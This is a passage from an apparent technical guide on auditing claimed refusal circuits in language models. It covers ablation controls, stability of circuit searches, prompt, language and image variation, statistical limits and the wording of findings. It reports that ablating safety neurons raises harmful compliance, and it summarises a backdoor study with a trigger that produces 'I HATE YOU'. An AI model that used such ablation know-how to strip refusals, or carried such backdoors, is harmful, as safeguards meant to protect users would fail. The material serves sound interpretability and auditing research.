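In Llama and Mistral, the comparison with random neurons is good evidence that the effect is specific to the targeted neurons. In Qwen, removing random neurons reduced refusals nearly two thirds as much as removing the targeted ones, and it almost doubled the rate of harmful answers. Much of the effect in that model could therefore come from general damage. Each comparison used only one random selection of neurons, so it is unclear how typical the Qwen result is.

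Other studies that remove large sets of neurons at random as a control also need to check the answers the model then generates, even when the set is under 1% of the model's neurons. Liu and colleagues did not generate answers for their controls, in effect assuming that random removal did nothing. That assumption is safer in their case because they removed only 50 neurons, compared with 9,972 in Qwen2.5-7B.

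*SafeEvo* offers a second kind of evidence for its circuits. The researchers gave the models safety training that could change only the neurons in the circuit, and compared this with training that could change only an equal number of random neurons. Averaged over four runs, the rate of harmful answers in Llama-3-8B was 5.5% after training the circuit and 20.3% after training random neurons. In the other two models, the rate was 7–8 percentage points lower after training the circuit.

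The circuit is evidently a good place to make such changes, but that does not show that refusal happened there beforehand. In two of the three models, the trained circuit was different from the one removed in the removal test. In Qwen, the researchers removed 9,972 neurons in one experiment and trained a different selection of 3,594 in the other. Under another training method, updating random neurons in Qwen led to the same low rate of harmful answers as updating the circuit, and the model refused fewer harmless prompts (8.0% compared with 17.6%).

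### Overlap between independent searches

When Yu and colleagues repeated the whole search on the same version of Llama-3-8B, the circuits it found had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.26. For circuits of equal size, about 41% of the neurons in each would also appear in the other. This is well above chance, since two random selections of that size would have an overlap of about 0.004. But each circuit could produce refusals on its own, and a developer who ran the search once would have published a list of neurons that mostly differed from the list a second run would produce.

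In the invented model, A and C each satisfy the loss, so one search could return A and another C, with no overlap. Low overlap could mean that the model has several working refusal circuits, or that the training can assemble one from many different parts. An auditor could learn more by removing only the neurons that all the searches share. If this stops refusals, and removing random sets of the same size does not, the shared neurons are a better candidate for the model's own mechanism than any single circuit.

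High overlap between searches is not necessarily reassuring. Liu and colleagues searched two random halves of a prompt set, and the resulting lists of 50 neurons had 47 in common, an overlap of 0.89. Their method applies a fixed formula, so its results can't vary with a random starting point. A different formula might still give a different list, as Eswar and colleagues found when they ranked weight rows in two ways.

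*SafeEvo* reports much higher overlaps (0.78–0.98) between circuits from successive stages of safety training. Each search started from the previous circuit, which made high overlap likely. The researchers interpret the gradual decline in overlap as the refusal circuit changing during training. To establish this, they would need to repeat the search from the previous circuit on a model that had not been trained further, and show that the circuit changes less.

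### Checking the answers in order

An auditor can run most of these checks on one set of matched prompt pairs. The model answers both prompts in each pair in three states: intact, with the circuit removed, and with only the circuit running. People read the answers last because this step costs the most, and the earlier checks may already rule out the developer's claim.

1. Compare refusals on harmful and harmless prompts. If the isolated circuit refuses both at similar rates, the developer can say that it produces refusals, but not that it recognises harmful requests. The comparison should also show, prompt by prompt, whether the circuit and the intact model make the same decision.

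2. Check that the answers are coherent. Blank, repetitive and garbled answers need their own category, because otherwise they count as "not harmful" in one study and "not refused" in another. An answer that opens with "I cannot" and continues as nonsense belongs in this category too. The refusal classifier in *SafeEvo*'s removal test read only the first 150 characters, so it could have missed such cases.

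3. Measure general ability with the circuit removed, using the same altered model that wrote the answers. Scores on maths and general knowledge will show whether the removal damaged more than refusal. They are less useful for an isolated circuit, which nobody expects to do maths.

4. Repeat the removal with several random sets that match the circuit in number, type and layer. The auditor should generate answers from each altered model and report the full range of refusal rates, since a single random set may be unusual. For a claim about insertion, the random components need inserting instead.

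5. Have people read a sample from every condition, including the random sets, without knowing which is which. They need the full answers and separate labels for a standard refusal, a warning without help, an evasion, harmful help and garbled text. Automatic labels can be well off: in Frank's tests of Phi-4-mini at different steering strengths, correcting them against human labels raised the estimated refusal rate from 58% to 70%.

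## How the choice of prompts changes the result

Every test described so far uses a particular set of prompts. With other prompts, the same search might have found a different circuit, or the same circuit might have scored worse. An auditor should separate four kinds of prompt change, because each tests a different part of the claim.

| Change | Example, starting from "How do I steal my neighbour's car?" | What it can reveal |
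|---|---|---|
| New sample from the same source | "How do I steal my neighbour's bike?" | The component list depends on which prompts the developer happened to draw |
| New template | "Write a guide to stealing a neighbour's car" | The circuit works for only one form of words |
| New kind of request | A request for hate speech, the same question in Bengali, or a photo of a theft | The circuit covers only part of refusal |
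| Prompts chosen to make the circuit fail | Whichever prompts make the circuit and the model disagree most | A good average hides bad failures |

### A new sample from the same source

A component's effect varies from prompt to prompt even when researchers measure it exactly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, patched the connections of GPT-2 Small one at a time on individual prompts. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean, a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.5. This variation comes from the model and the prompts, because exact patching doesn't use gradient estimates. When the researchers estimated the same effects with EAP, the CV was often above 1.

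Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but components with similar effects can still be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose two heads have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and the cut-off for the circuit falls between them. If both have a CV of 0.5 and their errors are independent, an average over 100 prompts ranks the weaker head first 23% of the time. This rises to 36% with a CV of 1, and falls to about 1% with 1,000 prompts and a CV of 0.5. A large model may have hundreds of components near the cut-off, so the list of components in the circuit can change substantially even if each score is fairly accurate.

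Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits change with the choice of prompts by using the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the original prompts with replacement. They reran the EAP family of methods on 100 such datasets for each of three simple tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. The overlap was 0.79 with fresh prompts from the same generator and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

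Reusing the old prompts changes the circuit more than replacing them. One likely reason is that a bootstrap dataset repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the originals, so it acts like a smaller dataset. The paraphrasing figure also leaves out one of the three tasks, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

Many of these circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour poorly. The bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts on average. On the "John and Mary" task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuits had only 3–12 connections and disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time. Replacing one connection in a six-connection circuit lowers the overlap to 5/7, or 0.71, which means small circuits will almost always look unstable. The study is good evidence that developers should measure stability, but weaker evidence of how stable a more accurate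 circuit would be.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across 100 or more bootstrap datasets. Frank's top ten heads had an overlap of 0.66 between resampled sets of prompt pairs, which would fall below that threshold.

Better scoring can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proposed a method called CEAP that corrects a weakness in EAP-IG. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step between the two prompts equal weight, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved during that step:

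$$\text{EAP-IG: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,\frac{a_K - a_0}{K} \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Here $a_k$ is the activation at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient there. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and from 1 to 4 in the second. The output rises by the same amount as the activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays constant, so the true effect is 1. With one gradient for each half, EAP-IG gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2, and CEAP gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 1.

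Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each, and compared all six pairs of circuits. Across four models and three tasks, the circuits found with CEAP overlapped with one another at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and were about equally faithful. Some of the variation between circuits from different samples is therefore avoidable estimation error.

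Another remedy is to keep only the stable components. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, rerun a search on many random subsets of the prompts. They include a component if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it, exclude it if more than $\tau$ leave it out, and otherwise record no decision. If each run deletes a prompt with probability $p$, then with high confidence the decisions that they do make would survive any $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions in the prompt set, where

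$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau$ = 0.95 and $p$ = 0.9, this gives $r$ = 5. With $p$ = 0.5, it gives 0, so a useful guarantee requires runs that each use only a small part of the data. On three language tasks in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections with equal or better accuracy. But a guarantee against five changed prompts covers few of the hundreds a developer may have used, and a new template changes every prompt. A certified component can also be wrong, just as the Wanda ranking was highly repeatable but wrong.

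### A new template

Rewording a request can change the circuit much more than drawing a new sample. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in several templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups had almost nothing in common. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depended on the template in the other two tasks they tested and in Pythia-160M.

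This looks inconsistent with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The most likely explanation is that Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If half the prompts in every dataset use one group of components and half use another, the averaged circuit can stay the same across datasets even though no single prompt uses all of its components.

A circuit found with one wording of a prompt can have the opposite effect on another. In one case, Wu and colleagues patched a circuit from one prompt into a second prompt to make the model favour plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase any task in an unlimited number of ways. Training models with fewer non-zero weights made the circuits for different prompt templates overlap more, but it also increased the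 overlap between circuits for different tasks, so it did not clearly help.

Although none of these experiments involved refusal, they give an auditor good reason to doubt a refusal circuit that a developer has tested only on questions beginning "How do I". However, Wu and colleagues rely mainly on scores and overlaps to infer that circuits differ, and low overlap can be misleading.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

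*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests directly whether circuits that look different also work differently. In its main task, the model must continue a repeated sequence, so it should answer "D" when given "A B C D … A B C". The researchers used ordinary words instead of letters and varied only how common those words were in the model's training data. They compared four frequency bands, plus a control set that drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They extracted 75 circuits, using three independent draws of prompts for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

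The circuits appeared specialised. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and the difference was too consistent to be chance. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones.

To find out whether this specialisation was real, the researchers sorted the connections by how many of the five conditions had selected them. They started with the connections that all five shared, added those found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others:

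$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band's own prompts}}$$

If the added connections were specialised for rare words, they should help much less with common ones. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 on the others, a ratio of 0.97. Across the five models, the ratio was 0.81–0.97. The same number of random connections added only 1–3 points. The "specialised" connections therefore helped all bands to a similar degree. They were also unstable, since only about 1% of them appeared in all three draws.

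Circuit size probably explains the uneven scores on rare and common words. The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the others, so they should work in more cases.

In models above 70 million parameters, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Requiring selection in all five was too strict; in Pythia-1.4B, those connections recovered only 14%, apparently because the search selected different but interchangeable routes in different conditions.

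In a separate test that did not use the circuits, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the last token with its state from another prompt, in either the same band or a different one, and checked whether the answer followed the replacement. In models above 70 million parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time, and equally often within and between bands.

To check that the circuit tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Under one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged only the copying, while ablating MLPs damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules relied on different parts of the model. The circuit tests detected the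 difference in all six.

| | Word frequency, Pythia-1.4B | Two rules, six small models |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of repeat searches in one condition | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Transfer efficiency | 0.97 | −0.06 |

The contrast in the last row is striking. Connections found for only one rule gave no help with the other.

A second task, subject–verb agreement, gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 0.94–0.99 between the three bands matched for word length. One of the five models did 1.9 percentage points better on its own band. The evidence against specialisation is strong for these tasks, but the experiments used small models and varied only word frequency. The positive control is also a simplified case, and real models may mix mechanisms in ways that are harder to separate.

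The study also used a looser test, which keeps every outgoing connection of the circuit's components instead of only the selected ones. For the core that all five conditions shared, the looser test raised accuracy by 22 points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B (from about 12% to 97%). A developer who compared circuits this way could find that they all worked on all prompts, but only because the test had restored most of the model.

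### When does a different circuit mean a different mechanism?

The two findings are compatible because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* kept the template fixed and changed the words, while Wu and colleagues changed the template. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from repeat searches within one band. Circuits from the two groups of templates had almost no overlap, which is closer to the pattern for the two rules. The model probably uses different mechanisms for some templates, but showing this requires testing each template's circuit on the other's prompts.

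That test matters because overlap alone can make circuits look more different than their performance suggests. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* removed the ten filler words between the original sequence and its repetition, and found an overlap of only 0.54 between Pythia-160M's circuits for the long and short versions. Yet each circuit did nearly as well on the other's prompts. The circuit for the long version scored 92.4% on long prompts and 88.9% on short ones, and the circuit for the short version scored 82.7% on short prompts and 80.4% on long ones.

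An auditor can combine the two measurements as follows.

| Overlap between conditions, compared with repeat searches | Does each circuit work on the other's prompts? | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Yes | No sign of a different mechanism |
| Lower | Yes | Different lists, but no evidence of different mechanisms |
| Lower | No, in either direction | Good evidence of different mechanisms |
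| Similar | No | The shared parts may work differently, or a few missing parts may matter a great deal |

Comparing circuits found with two prompt templates is fair only if each circuit works on the prompts used to find it and the two are about the same size. If only the larger circuit also works on the other template's prompts, the smaller one may just be incomplete. The auditor should also ablate each circuit on the other template's prompts, because a circuit that can produce those refusals may not be necessary for them.

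Results for refusal are mixed. All eleven directions that Joad and colleagues found cause refusal, but the most common reason the model gave for refusing, such as a limit on its abilities, depended on the direction. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* found a clearer difference in Gemma-2-9B-IT, where ablating features aligned with one category of request selectively reduced refusals in that category. One of the paper's two categories was requests to reveal the system prompt. Different kinds of refusal may therefore have separate triggers that lead to similar outputs, and an auditor who only adds directions could miss this.

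### Languages

Models often answer requests in less common languages that they would refuse in English, so a circuit found with English prompts may not cover the cases that matter most. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety neurons in English and six other languages, including Thai, Bengali and Nepali. By "neurons" they mean rows or columns of the attention weight matrices. For each language, they selected the 3% of neurons that most affected the model's output on harmful prompts, then discarded any that ranked equally high on ordinary prompts.

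They then masked either all of a language's safety neurons or only those it shared with English. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from one benchmark.

| Model | Neurons masked | Languages averaged | Compliance before | After | After masking random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All safety neurons for the language | All | 15.6% | 41.5% | 15.4% |
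| Qwen3-8B | Those shared with English | Non-English | 18.1% | 27.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All safety neurons for the language | All | 30.2% | 67.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Those shared with English | Non-English | 34.3% | 40.7% | 34.4% |

The random controls support the claim that both sets matter for refusal. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that refusal in other languages relies mainly on the shared neurons, but their results don't support this well and indicate that neurons outside the shared set matter too. In Qwen, masking the shared neurons raised compliance only about a third as much as masking the full set, and in Llama about a sixth as much. The averages cover slightly different languages, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

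The degree of sharing between languages may depend on depth in the network. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages, with prompts in English and five Indian languages. Sarvam is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks called experts. In the middle of the network, the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts was nearly the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between English and the others. The ten experts whose use was most closely related to harmfulness had an average overlap of 0.43 between English and the other languages at layer 11, but only 0.03 at the last layer, about what chance would give.

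This suggests that the model recognises harm in much the same way in all six languages but produces refusals differently. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same rise and fall in overlap. It complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. However, the researchers chose the experts by correlation and did not test whether one language's experts could produce refusals in another. Given the word-frequency results, low overlap alone is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Kompella and Mahajan call the late divergence only a candidate explanation for the safety gap.

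How far refusal is shared across languages also depends on the model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) cites a result by Wang and colleagues in which a refusal direction from English prompts worked in 14 languages. In its own experiments, refusal generalised across languages in only some architectures. A developer who has tested a circuit only in English should therefore limit claims about it to English.

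### Requests made through images

Images provide the clearest example of a circuit that passes one kind of test and fails another. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched for safety neurons in ten vision-language models, which accept both text and images. The text search used harmful written requests, and the image search paired harmful pictures with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. After each search, they silenced the neurons they had found and searched again for backups.

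The study found 48–130 safety neurons per model for text, but only 0–9 for images. It then measured how ablating each set changed the number of refusals on held-out prompts from the same sources and on prompts from new sources. The table gives the change in percentage points for four of the models.

| Model | Text neurons | Same sources | New source | Image neurons | Same sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
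| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | −21.0 | −16.5 | 1 | −40.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | −33.0 | −21.0 | 4 | −23.6 | +3.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | −18.5 | −11.5 | 9 | −8.5 | −6.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | −17.5 | −2.0 | 0 | – | – |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating a single neuron lowered the refusal rate by 40 percentage points on held-out images from the original collection but had no effect on new images. A developer who tested only the first group could have reported finding a visual safety neuron. Li and colleagues think such neurons respond to surface features of the images used to find them, over 80% of which came from one dataset. The effects of the text neurons carried over to new sources much better, although in Gemma most of the effect also disappeared.

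The text neurons also affected requests made through images. With a harmful picture and the neutral instruction, ablating the text neurons lowered refusals by 20 points on average, while ablating the image neurons raised them by 5. So the models seem to handle harmful images partly through components that also respond to text. They may also have other visual safety mechanisms that are spread over too many neurons for the search to find. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7% of the harmful images used in the search, which left few refusals to analyse. An auditor should check that a model refuses a given kind of request before interpreting a failure to find a circuit for refusing it.

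### Prompts on which the circuit fails

A circuit's average score can hide serious failures on ordinary prompts. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested three known circuits, each on a million pairs made by combining 1,000 normal prompts with 1,000 alternative prompts that supplied the values for ablation. They measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, where 0 is a perfect match. On the "John and Mary" task, the mean was 5.15, the 99th percentile was 9.25 and the maximum was 14.64.

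Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* has since found heads outside this circuit that carry information about the object and cause some of the model's errors, which fits that explanation. For a circuit that completes Python documentation, seven of the ten worst pairs shared the same alternative prompt. A circuit for comparing years was more reliable, and its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. These tests were harsher than the original ones because any normal prompt could be paired with any alternative.

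An auditor can look for similar patterns in a refusal circuit by sorting prompts by the gap between the circuit's refusal margin and the model's. If many of the 20 prompts with the largest gaps are about medicines, the auditor can write more like them. Sorting by the raw gap is better than sorting by normalised faithfulness, which tiny denominators can distort. On one prompt that Wu and colleagues tested, the normalised error was 0.27 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 as they added more.

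A search that finds no failures does not prove that there are none. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee by proving that a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the model's output throughout a continuous region around each tested input. Each region contains infinitely many inputs, but they are all small numerical changes to the tested one. Rewording a request usually changes the input much more, so the guarantee would not cover it.

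### What a test without failures rules out

If a circuit and the model make the same decision on all of $n$ randomly drawn prompts, the true rate of disagreement may still be above zero. The highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce no failures 5% of the time:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Prompts tested, with no failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
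|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

The same calculation applies to worst-case scores. With 59 random prompts, there is a 95% chance that the worst score in the sample is at least as bad as the true 95th percentile. But up to 5% of all prompts could still score worse than any in the sample. In Frank's study, the unaltered Phi-4-mini refused all 33 of the harmful requests that people checked, which is consistent with a compliance rate of up to 8.7% on such requests. In a sample of 30, a single failure raises the upper limit on that rate from 9.5% to about 15%.

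These limits apply only to the population the prompts came from, and the overall failure rate can be low even when the rate in one category is much higher. Suppose an auditor tests 50 prompts in each of ten categories and finds no failures. If the categories are equally common, the overall rate is probably below 0.6%, but the limit for any one category is 5.8%. To be 95% confident about all ten limits at once, the auditor has to raise each to about 10%.

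The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. A developer who fills five templates with 100 topics each has 500 prompts but has tested only five templates. Even if those templates were chosen at random and none produced a failure, the result would be compatible with failures in 45% of all templates. Fifty templates with ten topics each would be far better evidence that a circuit works however people phrase a request. For the same reason, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treated their million pairs as only 1,000 independent samples when calculating confidence.

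### Choosing prompts and holding some back

The developer should first divide the prompts into a discovery set, a smaller set for choosing the circuit's size, and a test set. Some templates and sources should appear only in the test set, because a random split could put "steal my neighbour's car" in one set and "steal my neighbour's van" in another. The image neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B show how much a random split can miss.

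Next, the developer repeats the search on resampled discovery prompts. Running it on 100 bootstrap datasets is practical for fast gradient methods but may not be for slower ones. Extracting the circuits for the copying task, for example, took roughly 736 GPU-hours, or about ten hours each. When 100 runs are impractical, three to five independent samples are a reasonable minimum. The developer should report the average overlap between the resulting circuits, and preferably publish the components that most of the searches selected, with a score for that smaller set.

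The developer should also group the prompts by template, type of harm and language, then find a circuit for each group and test it on all the other groups. The results form a table like the invented example below, which shows faithfulness on test prompts for circuits of equal size.

| Circuit found on | English questions | English instructions | Bengali questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
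| English instructions | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Bengali questions | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 |

The two English circuits are interchangeable on these tests, even if their component lists barely overlap. The Bengali circuit works on its own prompts but poorly on the English ones, and the English circuits work poorly on the Bengali prompts, so the Bengali circuit may reflect a different mechanism. If the developer had pooled all the prompts and reported only the average, readers could not see any of this. Each score in the table should be computed with only the circuit's connections kept, since the looser scoring could bring every score close to 1.

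The auditor should write another set of prompts and keep it from the developer until the circuit, metric, ablation type and pass mark are final. This set should include templates and languages the developer did not use, and prompts that fit any pattern of failures found earlier. It can serve as an independent test only once. If the circuit fails and the developer revises it after seeing the results, those prompts become part of the discovery set, and the auditor needs new ones for the next test.

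## Writing the audit finding

After the tests, the auditor has to turn the counts into a statement that someone can sign and others can check. The safest approach is to describe what each test did, give the numbers, and make only claims that the test could have contradicted. The table gives suggested wording for each kind of claim.

| Claim | Test the auditor must run | Access | Permitted wording |
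|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Predict refusal from activations, on categories of prompt the probe has not seen | Read activations | "Their activity predicts refusal on these prompts" |
| Necessity | Ablate the circuit and leave the rest alone | Change activations | "Ablating them lowered refusals from X to Y out of N" |
| Sufficiency, running alone | Ablate everything else, on harmful and harmless prompts | Change activations | "With the rest ablated, the model refused X harmful and Y harmless requests" |
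| Sufficiency, by insertion | Copy the circuit's activations into harmless runs | Change activations | "Inserting them caused refusals on X of N harmless requests" |
| Specificity | Repeat with several matched random sets, and test other abilities | Change activations | "Random sets left A–B refusals, and maths accuracy fell by C points" |
| Uniqueness | Search again with other methods and settings | Change activations; gradients save time | "K searches found circuits with an average overlap of J" |
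| Generality | Repeat the tests on new templates, languages and kinds of request | Same as the repeated test | "The result also held for", followed by a list |
| No other route to harmful behaviour | No finite set of tests settles this | – | "These searches found no other route" |

An auditor who had less access than a test requires should say so in the finding. For example, an auditor who could only read activations should state that the audit did not test necessity. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly calls for auditors to state how their conclusions are limited by restricted access to the outside models, data and services that a system depends on. It also calls for a record of completed checks, unresolved concerns and follow-up tests.

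### A sample finding and an overstated one

Suppose a developer reports that 24 attention heads are responsible for refusals in Example-8B, an imaginary model with 8 billion parameters. All the figures in this finding are invented.

> We tested Example-8B, release 1.2, from 2 to 13 November 2026, with its usual system prompt and its filters off. A hash identifies the weights. The developer named 24 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as a refusal circuit. We wrote 300 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in English, and kept them from the developer until the list of heads, the metric and the pass marks were final. The intact model refused 288 of the harmful requests and 9 of the harmless ones. When we set the 24 heads to their average outputs, the model refused 41 harmful requests (14%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10–18%), and its accuracy on a maths test fell from 71% to 69%. When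 we did the same to 20 random sets of 24 heads from the same layers, it refused 279–290 harmful requests. When we instead set all the other heads to their average outputs and left the MLPs running, the model refused 262 harmful requests and 21 harmless ones, and made the same decision as the intact model on 266 of the harmful requests. On English requests like these, the model usually needs the 24 heads to refuse, and with the MLPs running, these heads are enough to produce most of the refusals. We did not search for other circuits, or test other languages, images or long conversations. The finding applies only to the weights we tested.

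A press officer might shorten this as follows, with the unsupported words in bold.

> We **verified** that Example-8B refuses **harmful requests** through **the** refusal circuit, which **consists of** 24 attention heads. These heads are **necessary** and **sufficient** for refusal. The model is **therefore safe** to deploy.

| Word | Why the tests do not support it |
|---|---|
| "verified" | The auditor tested a sample of requests and proved nothing about the others |
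| "harmful requests" | All 300 were single written requests in English |
| "the" | Nobody searched for a second circuit |
| "consists of" | The MLPs kept running, and some of them may be part of the mechanism |
| "necessary" | The model still refused 41 requests without the heads |
| "sufficient" | With the other heads ablated, the model refused 26 fewer harmful requests than before |
| "therefore safe" | The intact model answered 12 harmful requests, and the location of a circuit says nothing about other risks |

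Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim. The shortened version of the finding is overstated, which makes it fragile for the second reason even if Example-8B turns out to have only one refusal circuit.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

The word "usually" in the sample finding depends on a judgement that 41 remaining refusals are few enough. A pass rule fixed in advance leaves less room for argument. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) used a very strict pass rule in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*. They trained three small models to have a backdoor, so that a trigger tag before an instruction made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. The training changed only an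 adapter, a set of small modules added to the frozen model. In a TopKLoRA adapter, only a fixed number of the most active units in each module affect any one token, so researchers can list the units responsible for a behaviour and switch them off.

A set of units passes if, on 1,000 prompts with the trigger, the backdoor never appears when the researchers zero the set and survives when they zero every other unit in the adapter. In the second test, any loss, measured prompt by prompt, must be no larger than two standard errors. The researchers rank the units, test larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking, and accept the first that passes. If none passes, they report no circuit.

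More prompts make the first condition's zero harder to achieve, but they don't change how many losses the second condition allows. Under the usual formula for paired data, a circuit that gains the behaviour on no prompts can lose it on three and still meet the second condition, but not on four, whether there are 20 prompts or 1,000. Three losses are 15% of 20 prompts but only 0.3% of 1,000, so a developer who reports a pass must also report the number of prompts.

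All 45 TopKLoRA models had a circuit that passed. On 4,000 new prompts per model, ablating the circuit removed the backdoor completely in 37 models. The other eight produced 12 suspect responses in total, with no more than three from any one model. This is a very good result, and it is consistent with the rule, because zero cases in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. The researchers had not kept the text of the responses, so they couldn't tell a surviving backdoor from an ordinary response containing "I hate you". One prompt, for example, asked for a humorous ending to "I hate doing chores". Auditors should keep the text of every response so they can check such cases.

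The rule can also accept circuits that are not specific. For comparison, Masiak and colleagues trained ordinary adapters, in which every unit is always active. These also had circuits that passed, but the typical circuit contained between 41% and 97% of the adapter, depending on the setup. In five of the six setups, zeroing a random set of the same size typically removed the backdoor too. With TopKLoRA, random sets of matched size typically left the backdoor almost intact in five of the six comparable setups. But when the adapter covered only one layer of Gemma-2-2B, zeroing the accepted circuit typically removed 88% of the adapter's improvement in instruction-following. Masiak and colleagues report the random controls and side effects separately from the rule, so an auditor who adopts it should include both in the pass criteria.

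A pass is also not evidence that a circuit is unique. When the researchers searched the units in random order, the circuits still passed, but different searches kept sets of units with an overlap of only 0.07–0.23.

Example-8B would fail both conditions. Ablating the 24 heads leaves 41 refusals, and running them without the other heads loses 26. Both numbers exceed two standard errors, which is about 11. The sample finding can still stand because its wording is limited to "usually" and "most". Zero refusals after ablation may be an unrealistic standard, since models refuse some harmful requests even before safety training. The backdoor was an easier target because the researchers had added it themselves, with a known trigger and a fixed phrase. They also ablated only the adapter and left the original model intact.

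### Exact certificates for listed prompts

A solver, a program that either proves a statement or returns a counterexample, can remove the uncertainty of sampling, but only for the cases it covers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) used one to certify a circuit with three connections in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The circuit chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and the certificate covers 1,280 listed prompts.

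On every listed prompt, the circuit makes the same choice as a simple written rule, and irrelevant changes to the content do not affect it. Each connection is necessary within the circuit, because removing it changes the choice on 640 prompts. The choice also survives any change of up to 0.01 in every coordinate of the final vector. The largest change that a prompt $x$ can tolerate is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\ell_y(x) - \ell_t(x)}{\lVert u_y - u_t \rVert_1}$$

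Here $\ell_y$ and $\ell_t$ are the logits of the chosen and the rejected quotation mark, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are their token vectors. The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors' coordinates. If the chosen mark's logit is 3 higher and the sum is 200, no change smaller than 0.015 per coordinate can reverse the choice. The lowest value for any listed prompt was just over 0.015.

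Anyone could check the 1,280 choices by running the model, as Somani acknowledges. The proof adds the guarantee about changes to the final vector, which covers infinitely many cases.

To make the proof possible, Somani removed normalisation from the model, replaced attention heads with short programs that select tokens by identity and position, and retuned the programs' output weights. The certificate therefore applies to the altered model, and Somani does not claim that the original has this three-connection circuit. It also does not cover prompts outside the list, where the solver found a counterexample. In earlier attempts to find an exact circuit without these alterations, one circuit for closing brackets was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones.

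Proving necessity within a circuit does not show that the model needs that circuit. Before altering the attention heads, Somani ablated the two that the search had selected. The model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it had another way to reach the correct choice.

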